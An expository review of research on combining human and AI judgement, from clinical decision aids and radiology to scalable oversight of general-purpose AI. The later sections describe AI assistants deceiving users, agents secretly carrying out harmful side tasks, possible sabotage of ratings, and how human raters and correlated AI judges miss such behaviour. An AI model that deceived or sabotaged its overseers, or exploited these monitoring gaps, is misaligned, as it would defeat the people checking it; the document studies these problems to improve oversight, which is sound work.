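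Practice helps reviewers only if there are cues to learn. If they improve on new cases, the aid's failures have a recognisable pattern, and someone should also tell the designers about it. If they do not improve after several hundred cases with immediate feedback, the failures probably have no pattern they can see, and the organisation has little reason to let their hunches overrule an aid that is right 98 percent of the time.

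Experienced staff can still contribute before any outcomes are known. In Klein's premortem, which Kahneman also favours, a team imagines that its plan has ended in disaster and spends two minutes writing down why. The method relies on evidence that people think of more criticisms when told that failure is certain. A hospital could do this before switching on a sepsis system. Nurses like Hart and Beebe might well write down dialysis and leukaemia, and the hospital could then check the system's past performance on those patients.

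## From 2016 on: experts working with opaque predictions

People can list in advance what a decision aid might get wrong only if they know roughly which facts it uses. They knew this about the older formulas. Anyone who read the Pennsylvania parole formula knew that it used only three facts about the prisoner.

Since the mid-2010s, many decision aids have been neural networks that learn from examples, and their users have no such list. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that "we should stop training radiologists now" because networks would do better within five years. One such network, trained on about 250,000 chest X-rays, gives a probability for each of several conditions. A radiologist who notices a faint shadow and sees a prediction of 40 percent cannot tell whether that figure already reflects the shadow.

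Meehl compared explicit rules with experts who often could not explain their conclusions. Neural networks do not fit this contrast. They are as consistent as rules, giving the same answer for the same image every time, but they are as hard to question as an expert's hunch. A radiologist who disagrees with a network cannot weigh its reasons against their own, because the network gives none and the radiologist often cannot explain theirs either.

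### The ceiling on complementarity

If the final answer is always either the person's or the AI's, their highest possible joint accuracy is the AI's accuracy plus the share of cases in which the AI is wrong and the person is right. For example, suppose the AI answers 90 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly and the person answers 80 percent correctly. If their errors are unrelated, the person is right on 80 percent of the questions the AI gets wrong, which is 8 percent of all questions, so their highest possible joint accuracy is 98 percent.

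The person's and the AI's errors are usually related, because a blurred scan, for example, is hard for both. If the person is right on only a fifth of the cases the AI gets wrong, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the ceiling on their combined accuracy falls to 92 percent, although neither has become less accurate.

| In 100 cases | Unrelated errors | Person right on a fifth of the AI's errors |
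|---|---|---|
| The person and the AI disagree | 26 | 14 |
| The person is right when they disagree | 8 | 2 |
| Right answers if someone always picks the right side | 98 | 92 |
| Right answers if someone picks a side at random | 85 | 85 |

To reach 98, the person has to overrule the AI in only the eight of the 26 disagreements where their own answer is right. Choosing between the two answers at random gives the average of the two accuracies, which is worse than following the AI every time. So 98 is the most the person could reach with the AI, and how close they get depends on which of its answers they overrule.

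### How often people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest review of such experiments. It covers 74 papers, selected from 5,126, that measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone, and the two together. These papers, published between January 2020 and June 2023, reported 106 experiments and 370 effects. The review compared the effects using Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations.

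On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), but clearly better than people alone (g = 0.64). So when the AI was the stronger partner, adding a person usually made the results worse.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were more accurate alone. When people were more accurate, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Two tasks from one research team illustrate this difference, because both used the same interface and participant pool, and the AI was equally accurate in both.

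| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Thomas Malone's explanation, in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, is that people who are better at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI. That is plausible, but stubbornness alone would produce part of the split. Suppose people are right 80 percent of the time and the AI 90 percent, with unrelated errors, and people keep their own answer in four out of five disagreements, chosen at random. They end up at 82 percent, eight points below the AI alone. If the accuracies are reversed, they end up at 88 percent, only two points below what they would score alone. Stubbornness cannot explain why people using AI sometimes do better than either would alone, as they did with the birds, because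 that takes some ability to tell which answer is more likely to be right.

The kind of task also mattered. Combinations fell behind (g = −0.27) when people chose from a fixed set of options, as they did in most of the experiments. They came out slightly ahead (g = 0.19) when people produced open-ended work such as text or images, but that result rests on only 34 effects and could be chance.

In more than 95 percent of the systems, the AI made a suggestion and the person made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the work in advance between the AI and people. The review therefore provides much more evidence about people as final judges of an AI's advice than about other arrangements. Its results also varied greatly between experiments, and most of the AI systems it covers are older than today's chatbots. Papers from 2026 still cite it for its overall findings.

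Newer data allow a comparison with the ceiling itself. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) collected the individual decisions from seven clinical studies. In each, clinicians made a diagnosis alone, saw the AI's answer, and then gave a final diagnosis. Five studies used a simulated AI, and the spinal X-ray and bowel-lesion studies used a real one. The last column gives the ceiling implied by the studies' counts.

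| What the clinicians judged | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians after seeing the AI | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 95% |
| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 80% |
| Risk of bleeding in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | 93% |
| Inflammation in the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 90% |
| Severity of ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 95% |
| Bowel lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 87% |
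| Spinal fractures | 79% | 78% | 88% | 95% |

Clinicians using the AI were more accurate than both the AI alone and unaided clinicians in three studies, the same three in which unaided clinicians were at least slightly more accurate than the AI. This matches the split that Vaccaro and colleagues found. None of the groups came close to the ceiling.

Campagner and colleagues prove when a clinician and an AI will succeed as a pair, provided that the clinician never changes an answer on which both agree. More than half of the answers the clinician overrides must be ones the AI got wrong, which is the usual condition for overriding a yes-or-no answer. In the cases where the clinician gives way to the AI, the clinician's first answer must also have been wrong more often than right.

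For the four failures, they propose a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages clinicians from correcting it. But by their own counts, clinicians in these studies overrode the AI too often. The radiologists who read knee scans disagreed with the AI 507 times and kept their own answer 440 times, but only 202 of those answers were right. They gave up a correct answer just 21 times. In the other three failures, clinicians kept their own answer in about 70 percent of disagreements. Asking clinicians to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's may have made them reluctant to change it.

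### Radiologists and a network's predictions

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at how people go wrong when they combine an AI's answer with their own. In the experiment, 227 professional radiologists from companies that read scans remotely assessed chest X-rays of 324 past patients. They estimated the probability of each condition and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. Depending on the case, they saw the X-ray alone or with the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both.

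Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the team used the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer. The network, which used only the image, agreed with the specialists more closely than 78 percent of the radiologists did. Before starting, the radiologists read about its performance and saw its output for 50 example patients. Only 16 percent of them thought the network inaccurate.

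The predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18 percent closer to the network's, and readings took 4 percent longer. The clinical history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4 percent, so they had useful information that the network lacked. The network was more accurate than most of them, but combining its predictions with their own judgement did not improve their accuracy on average.

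The average did not change because gains and losses offset each other. Predictions helped when the network gave a condition a very low probability and did harm when it gave a middling one. Radiologists who had been unsure did better with predictions, while those who had been confident that nothing was wrong did worse. A person who used the extra information properly would never do worse with it on average, so the harm needs an explanation.

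Agarwal and colleagues compared several models of how the radiologists changed their minds. In the best-fitting model, the radiologists made two mistakes. They gave the network's evidence only about a quarter of its full weight, but gave their own nearly full weight (0.88). They also treated the network's prediction as if it came from a separate source, although it was based on the same X-ray they had read.

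Giving evidence too little weight can't explain the harm, because it moves an estimate in the right direction but not far enough. Treating shared evidence as separate can move it in the wrong direction. Suppose that one patient in ten has a condition, a radiologist who studies the film puts the chance at 60 percent, and the network gives 40 percent:

1. Compared with the average patient, 40 percent is high. The odds are 2 to 3 instead of 1 to 9, or six times as high.
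2. A radiologist who takes this as separate evidence multiplies their own odds of 3 to 2 by six, which gives 9 to 1, or 90 percent.
3. With the weights that the radiologists actually used, the estimate rises to about 70 percent.
4. But the network examined the same film and reached a lower figure than the radiologist. That is more likely to be a reason to go below 60 percent.

When the network's probability lay between 20 and 60 percent, radiologists who saw it tended to raise their estimates, though they would have lowered them if they had allowed for the fact that the network had read the same film. The team calculates that ignoring this overlap shifts the estimate in the wrong direction in 22.5 percent of readings.

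A formula could combine the network's predictions with the radiologists' judgement better than the radiologists did. The network scored 0.85 on a scale from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking of patients. A formula that combined its prediction with an estimate the radiologist had made without seeing that prediction scored 0.88. The researchers fitted the formula to the same cases, so 0.88 may be slightly too high. The result still resembles Einhorn's, in which a formula used the pathologists' information better than the pathologists did.

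Agarwal and colleagues propose a different remedy, in which the network settles the cases with confident predictions and a radiologist reads the rest, usually without seeing the prediction. This could lead to fewer costly errors than radiologists make now and save about $4.90 of their time per patient. Even if a missed diagnosis were extremely expensive, radiologists would read only about half the cases.

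Under the proposal, radiologists who see only the unclear films may get used to finding something wrong, and they would lose the practice that easy cases give them. The researchers concede that people may work differently when they know how cases are assigned to them. Their calculation also covers only one condition at a time, although a patient can have several.

Slightly under half of the radiologists improved with the predictions. Experience and unaided accuracy did not distinguish them from the rest, but a later analysis that Agarwal and colleagues cite found larger gains among radiologists who judged their own accuracy well. That makes sense, since radiologists need to know how often they are wrong to know when to defer to a prediction.

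The radiologists in this experiment had little time to get to know the network, but in ordinary work people's habits change. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced software for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. At first radiologists rejected 30 percent of the clots that the software flagged. By the second year they rejected 12 percent, though some still rejected half and others almost none.

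The fall could mean that the radiologists learned when to believe the software, or that they stopped checking so carefully. Patients' death rates did not change, while the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled. That is reassuring about the faster pace, but death rates depend on many things besides how scans are read, so accuracy could have changed modestly in either direction without a visible effect on them.

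### Shared information and shared errors

Two theoretical papers from 2026 examine when to expect such problems. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) start from correlation neglect, the economists' term for the radiologists' mistake of treating two opinions as independent when they rest partly on the same evidence. In their model, the person and the AI each draw on a common pool of clues to estimate a quantity. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has.

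The model measures information as precision, which is one divided by the variance of an estimate's error. Call the precision of what everybody knows beforehand τ₀, of the person's clues τ_H, and of the AI's clues τ_A. The person's average squared error is then 1/(τ₀ + τ_H), and the AI's is 1/(τ₀ + τ_A). If the person sees the AI's estimate and ignores the overlap, the average squared error is:

1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

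The last term is the loss caused by the overlap. It is zero when λ is zero, because the two opinions are then independent. The table sets τ₀ and τ_H to 1 and assumes that the person already has 60 percent of the AI's clues. Lower numbers are better.

| Precision of the AI's clues | Person alone | AI alone | Person who sees the AI's answer and ignores the overlap | Ideal combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
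| 0.2 (much weaker than the person) | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 | 0.492 |
| 1 (as strong as the person) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.444 |
| 1.5 (stronger than the person) | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 | 0.397 |

In this example, a weak AI makes the person slightly worse, an equally good one produces complementarity, meaning the pair does better than either partner alone, and a stronger one does better without the person. These changes occur at AI precisions of 0.4 and about 1.2. Even a weak AI helps when the overlap is below one half, but no AI produces complementarity when it is above 0.75.

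The model implies that if AI keeps improving and people keep ignoring the overlap, the AI alone eventually gives the best answers. An ideal reasoner would always improve on the AI's answer, because the person has clues that the AI lacks, but the gain in the last row of the table is tiny. Two features of the model limit what it can predict. First, people in the model give the AI's estimate its full weight, whereas the radiologists gave it a quarter of that, which reduced both the benefit and the harm. Second, the overlap stays fixed as the AI improves, which is realistic only if the AI keeps drawing on the same kinds of source. A hospital that connects its software to new sensors, for example, changes the overlap.

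Amin and colleagues assume that people at least know how accurate the AI is, but people often don't, because the model or the task is new. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, find that a person in that position is certain to gain from an AI's forecasts if the forecasts carry some minimum of real information and the two sets of errors are negatively correlated, so that the AI tends to guess too high where the person guesses too low. If the errors are positively correlated, a gain is certain only when the AI is informative enough, and the person unreliable enough, to outweigh the correlation, in which case the person is mainly replacing their own judgement with the AI's.

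Byun and Wilder then measured the correlation between human errors and those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. It was 0.96 on 7,383 human forecasts from ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events, and 0.22 on predictions of the results of 43 social-science experiments.

The ForecastBench figure is hard to interpret. On yes-or-no questions, two forecasters who both stay near 50 percent will miss by nearly the same amount every time, whatever their reasons. The human forecasts also may not represent capable forecasters, because their average squared error was 0.51, about twice what someone would get by answering 50 percent to every question. The social-science figure is lower and more believable.

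Instructions to the model did not reliably fix the problem. Byun and Wilder told it to correct for likely human errors, to argue against the obvious view, or to use different information. Of the 12 combinations of instruction and task, only the instruction to argue against the obvious view, applied to the social-science experiments, made the correlation negative. Combining those forecasts with people's reduced the squared error by about 6 percent, compared with 3 percent for the model's ordinary forecasts, even though the contrarian forecasts were less accurate on their own. An organisation that picks a model to advise its staff by accuracy alone may therefore pick one that helps them less.

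### Doctors with language models

Unlike with the radiologists' network, doctors can ask a language model for its reasons, question them, and tell it about facts it has missed, which ought to help. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a late-2023 test of whether doctors diagnose better with a language model. Fifty American doctors had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. All could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4.

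For each case, the doctors named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one, and proposed up to three next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. The median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, an adjusted difference of two points (95 percent confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone, which the researchers ran three times on each case, scored 92 percent.

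*Augmentation or erosion?* points out that this interval rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. It adds that nobody has tested Goh and colleagues' explanations for the shortfall, which included poor prompts and doctors who stuck with their first idea. Two features of the trial favoured the model. The researchers refined their prompt in advance, while 16 of the 25 doctors with GPT-4 had used it less than once a month or never. The scoring also rewarded full lists of evidence, which a language model produces in seconds but a doctor with ten minutes per case may cut short. So part of the gap between 92 and 76 percent may reflect how much the doctors wrote down rather than how well they reasoned.

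Later trials changed the conditions. *From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 trial with 70 clinicians, had the clinician and a customised GPT model assess each case independently. The model then summarised where the two agreed and disagreed and commented on each point. Clinicians averaged 85 percent when they saw the model's opinion before giving theirs and 82 percent when they gave theirs first, compared with 75 percent with the usual resources.

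In Pakistan, the group that later tested doctors with deliberately wrong advice first ran a trial in which doctors received 20 hours of training in using AI. The trial ran from December 2024 to May 2025, according to its preprint, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*. LUMS, the Lahore university where the researchers work, reports that the 58 doctors in the published analysis averaged 71 percent on diagnostic reasoning with GPT-4o and 43 percent with ordinary online resources.

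| Trial | Doctors with usual resources | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, no training | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *From Tool to Teammate*, independent opinions and a summary | 75% | 82% or 85% | 90% |
| LUMS, 20 hours of training | 43% | 71% | Above 71% |

The gain ranged from two points to 28. Training may explain some of the difference, but the Pakistani doctors also started from a much lower score, which left them more room to improve, and the trials used different models. Nobody has randomly assigned doctors to training or no training with the same model and cases, so the effect of training alone is unknown. Doctors with AI did not do better than the AI alone in any trial, although the gap in *From Tool to Teammate* was small enough to be due to chance.

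In the Pakistani trial, the doctors outscored the AI in 31 percent of cases. Ihsan Qazi, who led the work, said the AI seemed to have missed warning signs and facts about the patient's circumstances in these cases. Some of the 31 percent is probably luck, since scores vary from case to case. But doctors could bring the combined result closer to the ceiling if they could recognise such cases at the time and follow the AI in the rest.

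All these trials used written cases, as the MYCIN test did, so the scores could not reflect a doctor's advantage in observing patients or failure to notice something.

### Why explanations seldom help, and what does better

In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested whether explaining an AI's predictions improves people's decisions, using tasks such as judging the tone of product reviews and answering questions from a law-school admission test. They chose an AI about as accurate as the participants so that the two together might outperform either alone. People working with the AI did outperform both, but adding explanations did not increase the gain. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

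Vaccaro and colleagues likewise found that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference across the 106 experiments they reviewed. Some kinds of explanation could still help, since the review pooled many kinds and the average could hide the effect of a helpful one.

The reason seems to be that an explanation usually supports the answer it comes with. A list of the words that made a review seem positive is nearly as convincing when the review is sarcastic. To decide whether to overrule the AI, a person needs to know how this case differs from those the AI gets right, and a justification of the answer rarely includes that. Explanations are more useful when a person can check their steps, but diagnosing a shadow on a film has no such steps.

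One alternative is to make people think before they see the AI's answer. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that required participants to decide first, to wait, or to ask for the AI's suggestion. These designs reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions more than simple explanations did. Participants liked the most effective designs least, which makes them hard to keep in use. The knee-scan results also suggest that people who decide first may hold on to wrong answers. The better design depends on whether its users defer too much or too little to the AI, which an organisation has to measure before choosing.

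Campagner and colleagues recommend that software show how reliable it is on similar cases, or offer an alternative diagnosis. The coloured lights that helped doctors catch planted errors in the Pakistani group's later experiment were a version of this.

Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLLLM*, train a language model to point out information that a recommendation has left out. In one of their examples, a network estimates the risk of heart trouble from an X-ray, and the language model reads the radiologist's written report. The researchers use past cases to estimate how much each finding in a report would improve a decision that already takes the network's estimate into account. During training, the model receives a reward for findings that would improve the decision and none for findings that are not in the report. A finding that the network's estimate already reflects gets little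 reward, even if it is medically important.

This directly addresses correlation neglect, because the reader no longer has to guess which facts the recommendation already covers. To test the method, the researchers built a recommendation that deliberately ignored two findings, fluid in the lungs and fluid around them, and the model recovered such missing findings. In a separate experiment on moderating online content, people made better decisions with the model's help. The method works only if someone has written down the missing fact.

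## From 2022 on: people checking general-purpose AI systems

The radiologists and doctors in these experiments judged patients. Since about 2022, AI safety researchers have asked people to judge whether an AI system's answer is true or its code works, and sometimes whether the system is deceiving its user.

Developers depend on such judgements to train general-purpose systems. People rate a system's answers, and developers adjust the system towards answers that earn high ratings. If the raters regularly miss some kind of error, the training rewards it, and the system gets better at producing answers that look right.

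The method that Meehl's successors used needs recorded outcomes, so it is hard to apply here. Usually nobody records whether a long answer to a legal question was sound, so the rater's verdict may be the only record. A formula fitted to those verdicts would copy the raters' mistakes, as the models of Goldberg's psychologists did. The rater may also be less able than the system. This is Bainbridge's problem of checking a better judge, extended to almost any kind of mental work, and AI safety researchers call it the problem of scalable oversight.

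### An unreliable assistant and a critic of code

In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed "sandwiching", a way to study the problem while experts could still do better than AI. Researchers choose a task on which a model does better than ordinary people but worse than specialists. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the specialists then check the results.

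Bowman, Hyun and colleagues reported the first test in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), using existing answer keys in place of specialists. Five people answered specialised exam questions, and another five answered questions about stories of some 5,000 words, with only five minutes for each. Both groups could chat with an Anthropic language model that often made mistakes.

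| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts, from earlier estimates | 90% | 94% |

People using the model scored about ten points higher than the model alone. They learned to trust it on facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Some restarted the conversation to see whether the answer changed, or asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question. For the stories, they asked for a quotation and looked it up. These checks let them test an answer without working it out themselves.

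The experiment was easier than real oversight in one way, because participants saw the right answer after every question. If the system were better than every expert, nobody could show them that answer. Bowman and colleagues also left out the best person in each group, because these two scored 84 and 89 percent unaided, above the model. The design required excluding them, but they were the people the model was least likely to help. Even with feedback, the participants trusted some answers too much. The four remaining participants' combined confidence reached the maximum of 99 percent on 84 of the 100 exam questions, and they were right on 81 percent of those 84.

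In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 to criticise code that ChatGPT had written. To test the critic, they paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into the code and record them. The critic caught many more of these bugs than the human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about fifty minutes on each piece of code.

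The researchers also tested the critic on mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself, and raters preferred the critic's review to a human one in 63 percent of comparisons. The comparisons included only mistakes that a reviewer had already spotted, so the critic's advantage may be larger on mistakes that people overlook.

Some reviewers started from the critic's comments and edited them. Their reviews were more complete than those people wrote alone, but no more complete than the critic's own. They contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than the critic's. Reviewers often deleted the critic's comments and less often added new ones, so they contributed mainly by removing false alarms. That is easier than finding problems the critic missed, as it is for doctors whose software marks growths during a colonoscopy.

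McAleese and colleagues then ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic flagged a problem, a second person who read its comments agreed in 24 percent of cases that the fault was serious. Without a critique, second raters marked down only 6 percent of "flawless" answers. Part of the gap arose because the critic had picked out the doubtful answers, and some reviewers may simply have accepted its comments. Still, raters had evidently been approving faulty answers, which then went into training.

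### Sending the doubtful cases to people

If people add little by editing an AI's work, an organisation could instead give them only the doubtful cases, as Agarwal and colleagues proposed for chest X-rays. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tried this on fact-checking in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They built an AI checker that used a search engine to look up each of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. They ran it 50 times per sentence and used the share of runs that gave the most common verdict as its confidence.

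The checker was right on 87.7 percent of the sentences, and the majority verdict of several paid raters on 80.6 percent. But on the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was 62 percent or lower, the checker was right on only 60.5 percent and the raters on 71.3 percent. Using the raters' verdict for those sentences and the checker's for the rest was right on 89.3 percent overall. The gain was small because those 280 sentences were only 15 percent of the total.

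Jain and colleagues also tested nine ways of helping the raters with these doubtful sentences. The best was to show only the search results and quotations the checker had found, without its reasoning or verdict. This raised individual raters' accuracy from 71 to 79 percent when the checker was right, and did not lower it when the checker was wrong (64 percent with the evidence, 62 without). Adding the reasoning and verdict helped more when the checker was right but made raters less accurate when it was wrong. With the evidence alone, the combined accuracy reached 91.3 percent, one of the few clear cases of complementarity with an AI that is better than the people.

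In a later round, raters from the same pool scored 83 percent unaided, up from 75 percent, and showing them the evidence no longer made a detectable difference. Showing them the checker's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them worse. Dividing the sentences between people and the checker still helped, with a combined score of 90.3 percent.

A study from May 2026 tried the same division on a much wider range of tasks. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, collected 1,886 items that tested expert knowledge, facts, the reading of long texts and the detection of deceptive AI assistants. They set aside 300 factual questions that the AI answered almost perfectly. They combined human and AI answers to the rest in four steps:

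1. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, with a confidence figure each time. Its most common answer counted as the AI's answer.
2. Three to five people, from a pool of about 420 recruited online, answered the same question without seeing the AI's answer, and gave their own confidence.
3. On 40 percent of the questions, the researchers compared confidence with accuracy and rescaled it. If answers given with 90 percent confidence were right 70 percent of the time, for example, 90 became 70.
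4. On the other 952 questions, a rule chose between the two answers. One version took the people's answer only if their confidence was above one threshold and the AI's below another.

The AI alone was right on 68.9 percent of these 952 questions, the majority of the human raters on 49.9 percent, and the best rule on 69.3 percent. That rule's gain of 0.4 points over the AI alone is about four questions, and the study was far too small to distinguish it from no gain.

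The AI was wrong and the human majority right on only 8.9 percent of questions, so even a perfect choice between their answers would have been right only about 78 percent of the time. Those questions made up more than a quarter of the AI's errors, but the rules found hardly any of them. The rules used the AI's answer for at least 93 percent of the questions, because its confidence was much the same whether it was right or wrong. On the transcripts of possibly deceptive assistants, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

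The rules did better than average on fact-checking, raising accuracy on web-search questions from 86.7 to 88.3 percent, the same 1.6-point gain that Jain and colleagues got with this method. That is only three questions out of 180, but it suggests that the two studies differ mainly in their tasks. A search turns up evidence that can agree or conflict, so a checker whose verdicts vary may well be wrong. When a model reads a transcript and misses the deception every time, its verdicts don't vary, so there is no such sign of error.

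Xu and colleagues then gave people help with the 122 test questions on which the AI's confidence was lowest. In one version, people saw the AI's two most likely answers with short explanations. Their individual accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, just above the AI's 37.7. It rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI had answered correctly and by 5.3 points, which may be due to chance, on those it had answered wrongly. People mostly adopted good suggestions and rarely used the help to catch a bad one.

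In the other version, the AI split each question into parts, and people had to answer the parts where its confidence was low. This helped with web searches and long texts. But on the 17 transcripts of possibly deceptive assistants, the combined answers were all wrong, whereas the majority of unaided people had been right on nine. The AI had divided up the subject of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and none of the parts covered whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

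### More accurate people who correct less

Several of the same researchers published a larger study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), in October 2026. Its 416 raters judged 3,957 items from eight datasets. Depending on the item, they decided whether a household robot should carry out a risky instruction, whether an AI system was lying, or which of two replies a user had preferred. Three people judged each item unaided and three judged it with each of two kinds of help, for a total of 35,613 judgements.

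The majority answer of three unaided people was right on 62.5 percent of items, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3 percent. The majority was right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7 percent, so someone who always picked the correct answer when either had it would score 78.0 percent. Most real work would leave less room to improve on the model, because the researchers had looked for tasks on which a test model scored below 70 percent. Some of the 12.7 percent may also be mistakes in the answer keys, since the study accepted datasets with up to 10 percent wrong labels.

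No method came near the ceiling. The researchers tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-AI pairing. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, the average was 0.3 points below the better of the two sources alone. Fact-checking was again an exception. Unaided raters raised Sonnet's score from about 81 to 86 percent, but they hardly improved on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which already scored 89 percent.

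The two kinds of help resembled those in the May study. In one, Gemini split each task into parts and filled in the answers it was confident of. This raised people's overall accuracy from 62.5 to 64.5 percent. But on the same items, when Gemini was wrong, people gave the right answer only 21.8 percent of the time, down from 36.2 percent. The table shows how both can happen, with the study's figures rounded to 100 questions.

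| Right answers from | 63 questions that Gemini got right | 37 questions that Gemini got wrong | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 49 | 13 | 62 |
| People with Gemini's help | 57 | 8 | 65 |
| Someone who copies Gemini | 63 | 0 | 63 |

With help, people got eight more answers right on questions that Gemini had answered correctly, and five fewer on questions it had got wrong. Their score went up, but the best possible score from choosing between their answers and Gemini's fell from 76 to 71. The last row shows the extreme case, a person who copied every answer, who would be slightly more accurate than unaided people but useless as an overseer. An organisation that tested only its reviewers' accuracy would conclude that the help had worked.

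The other kind of help showed people three possible answers from Sonnet, in random order and without its confidence. Overall accuracy fell to 61.7 percent, and accuracy on the items that Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7 to 20.6 percent. On the lie-detection items where Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another on the list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11 percent of the time. Help also made people worse at stopping unsafe robot plans. They judged 89.7 percent of the detailed unsafe plans correctly without help, compared with 81.2 and 84.9 percent with the two kinds of help.

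Shi and colleagues did not randomly assign people to the three conditions, so some of these differences may come from who took part. Still, the differences are in the same direction as those in the two earlier studies and the experiments on explanations. In the DeepMind study, showing raters evidence without a verdict avoided the problem, at least until they had more practice.

### Why keep people in the check

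Researchers who found that adding people to a good AI checker gains less than half a point, or loses a little, still want people involved rather than leaving one AI system to check another. One reason Xu and colleagues give is that AI overseers may share blind spots with the systems they monitor.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family passed 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate. They also found that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models improved. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how a judge accepts a wrong answer when it would have given the same wrong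 answer itself.

Adding more AI judges to a panel helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) calculates that a panel of k judges is equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. The correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and even a much larger panel of such models could not exceed 2.6. On three sets of test questions, the panel beat its best member once, by 0.2 points, and lost to it twice. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that averaging cannot remove a mistake that all the judges make. Adding a different type of judge may not help either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of another kind of AI grader.

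The October study offers the most direct evidence that people make different errors from AI models. The correlation between people's errors and a model's was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. Unaided people were less accurate than either model, yet on seven of the eight datasets they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did. In reports about insider trading, for instance, people corrected Sonnet in 31 cases where it had wrongly judged that an AI system was lying, and they made the opposite mistake in only two. A less accurate checker can therefore be more useful than a more accurate one. But this advantage applies to people who have not seen the AI's answer, and the help given in these studies reduced it.

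Another argument, made by Jain and colleagues, is that people are by definition more accurate about what people prefer, and that preferences change in ways no AI could work out without asking. This is convincing about a person's own wishes, but a paid rater usually judges on behalf of somebody else, and there the evidence is less favourable. When Shi and colleagues asked raters which of two replies a user had preferred, the majority choice of unaided raters matched the user's 46 percent of the time and Sonnet's did 53 percent of the time, both close to guessing. (The raters could not see the earlier conversation, which may have mattered.) The argument supports asking the people affected, or having people decide what a system should aim for (as the Denver policymakers did with their bullet), much more than it supports having strangers approve one answer after another.

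Jain and colleagues also worry that a capable system might deliberately sabotage the ratings, whereas societies have long practice in guarding against dishonest people. Average accuracy on test questions cannot measure the value of a safeguard against sabotage, so the small gains do not refute the argument. The tests do show that people are currently not very good at spotting sabotage. In the May study, people read transcripts in which an AI agent had sometimes carried out a harmful side task while doing its normal work. Their majority verdict was right on 42 percent of the transcripts, compared with 58 percent for GPT-5-mini. People did better when an assistant tried to manipulate a user, scoring 83 percent against GPT-5-mini's 82. They seem to recognise social pressure and everyday fraud more readily than technical sabotage.

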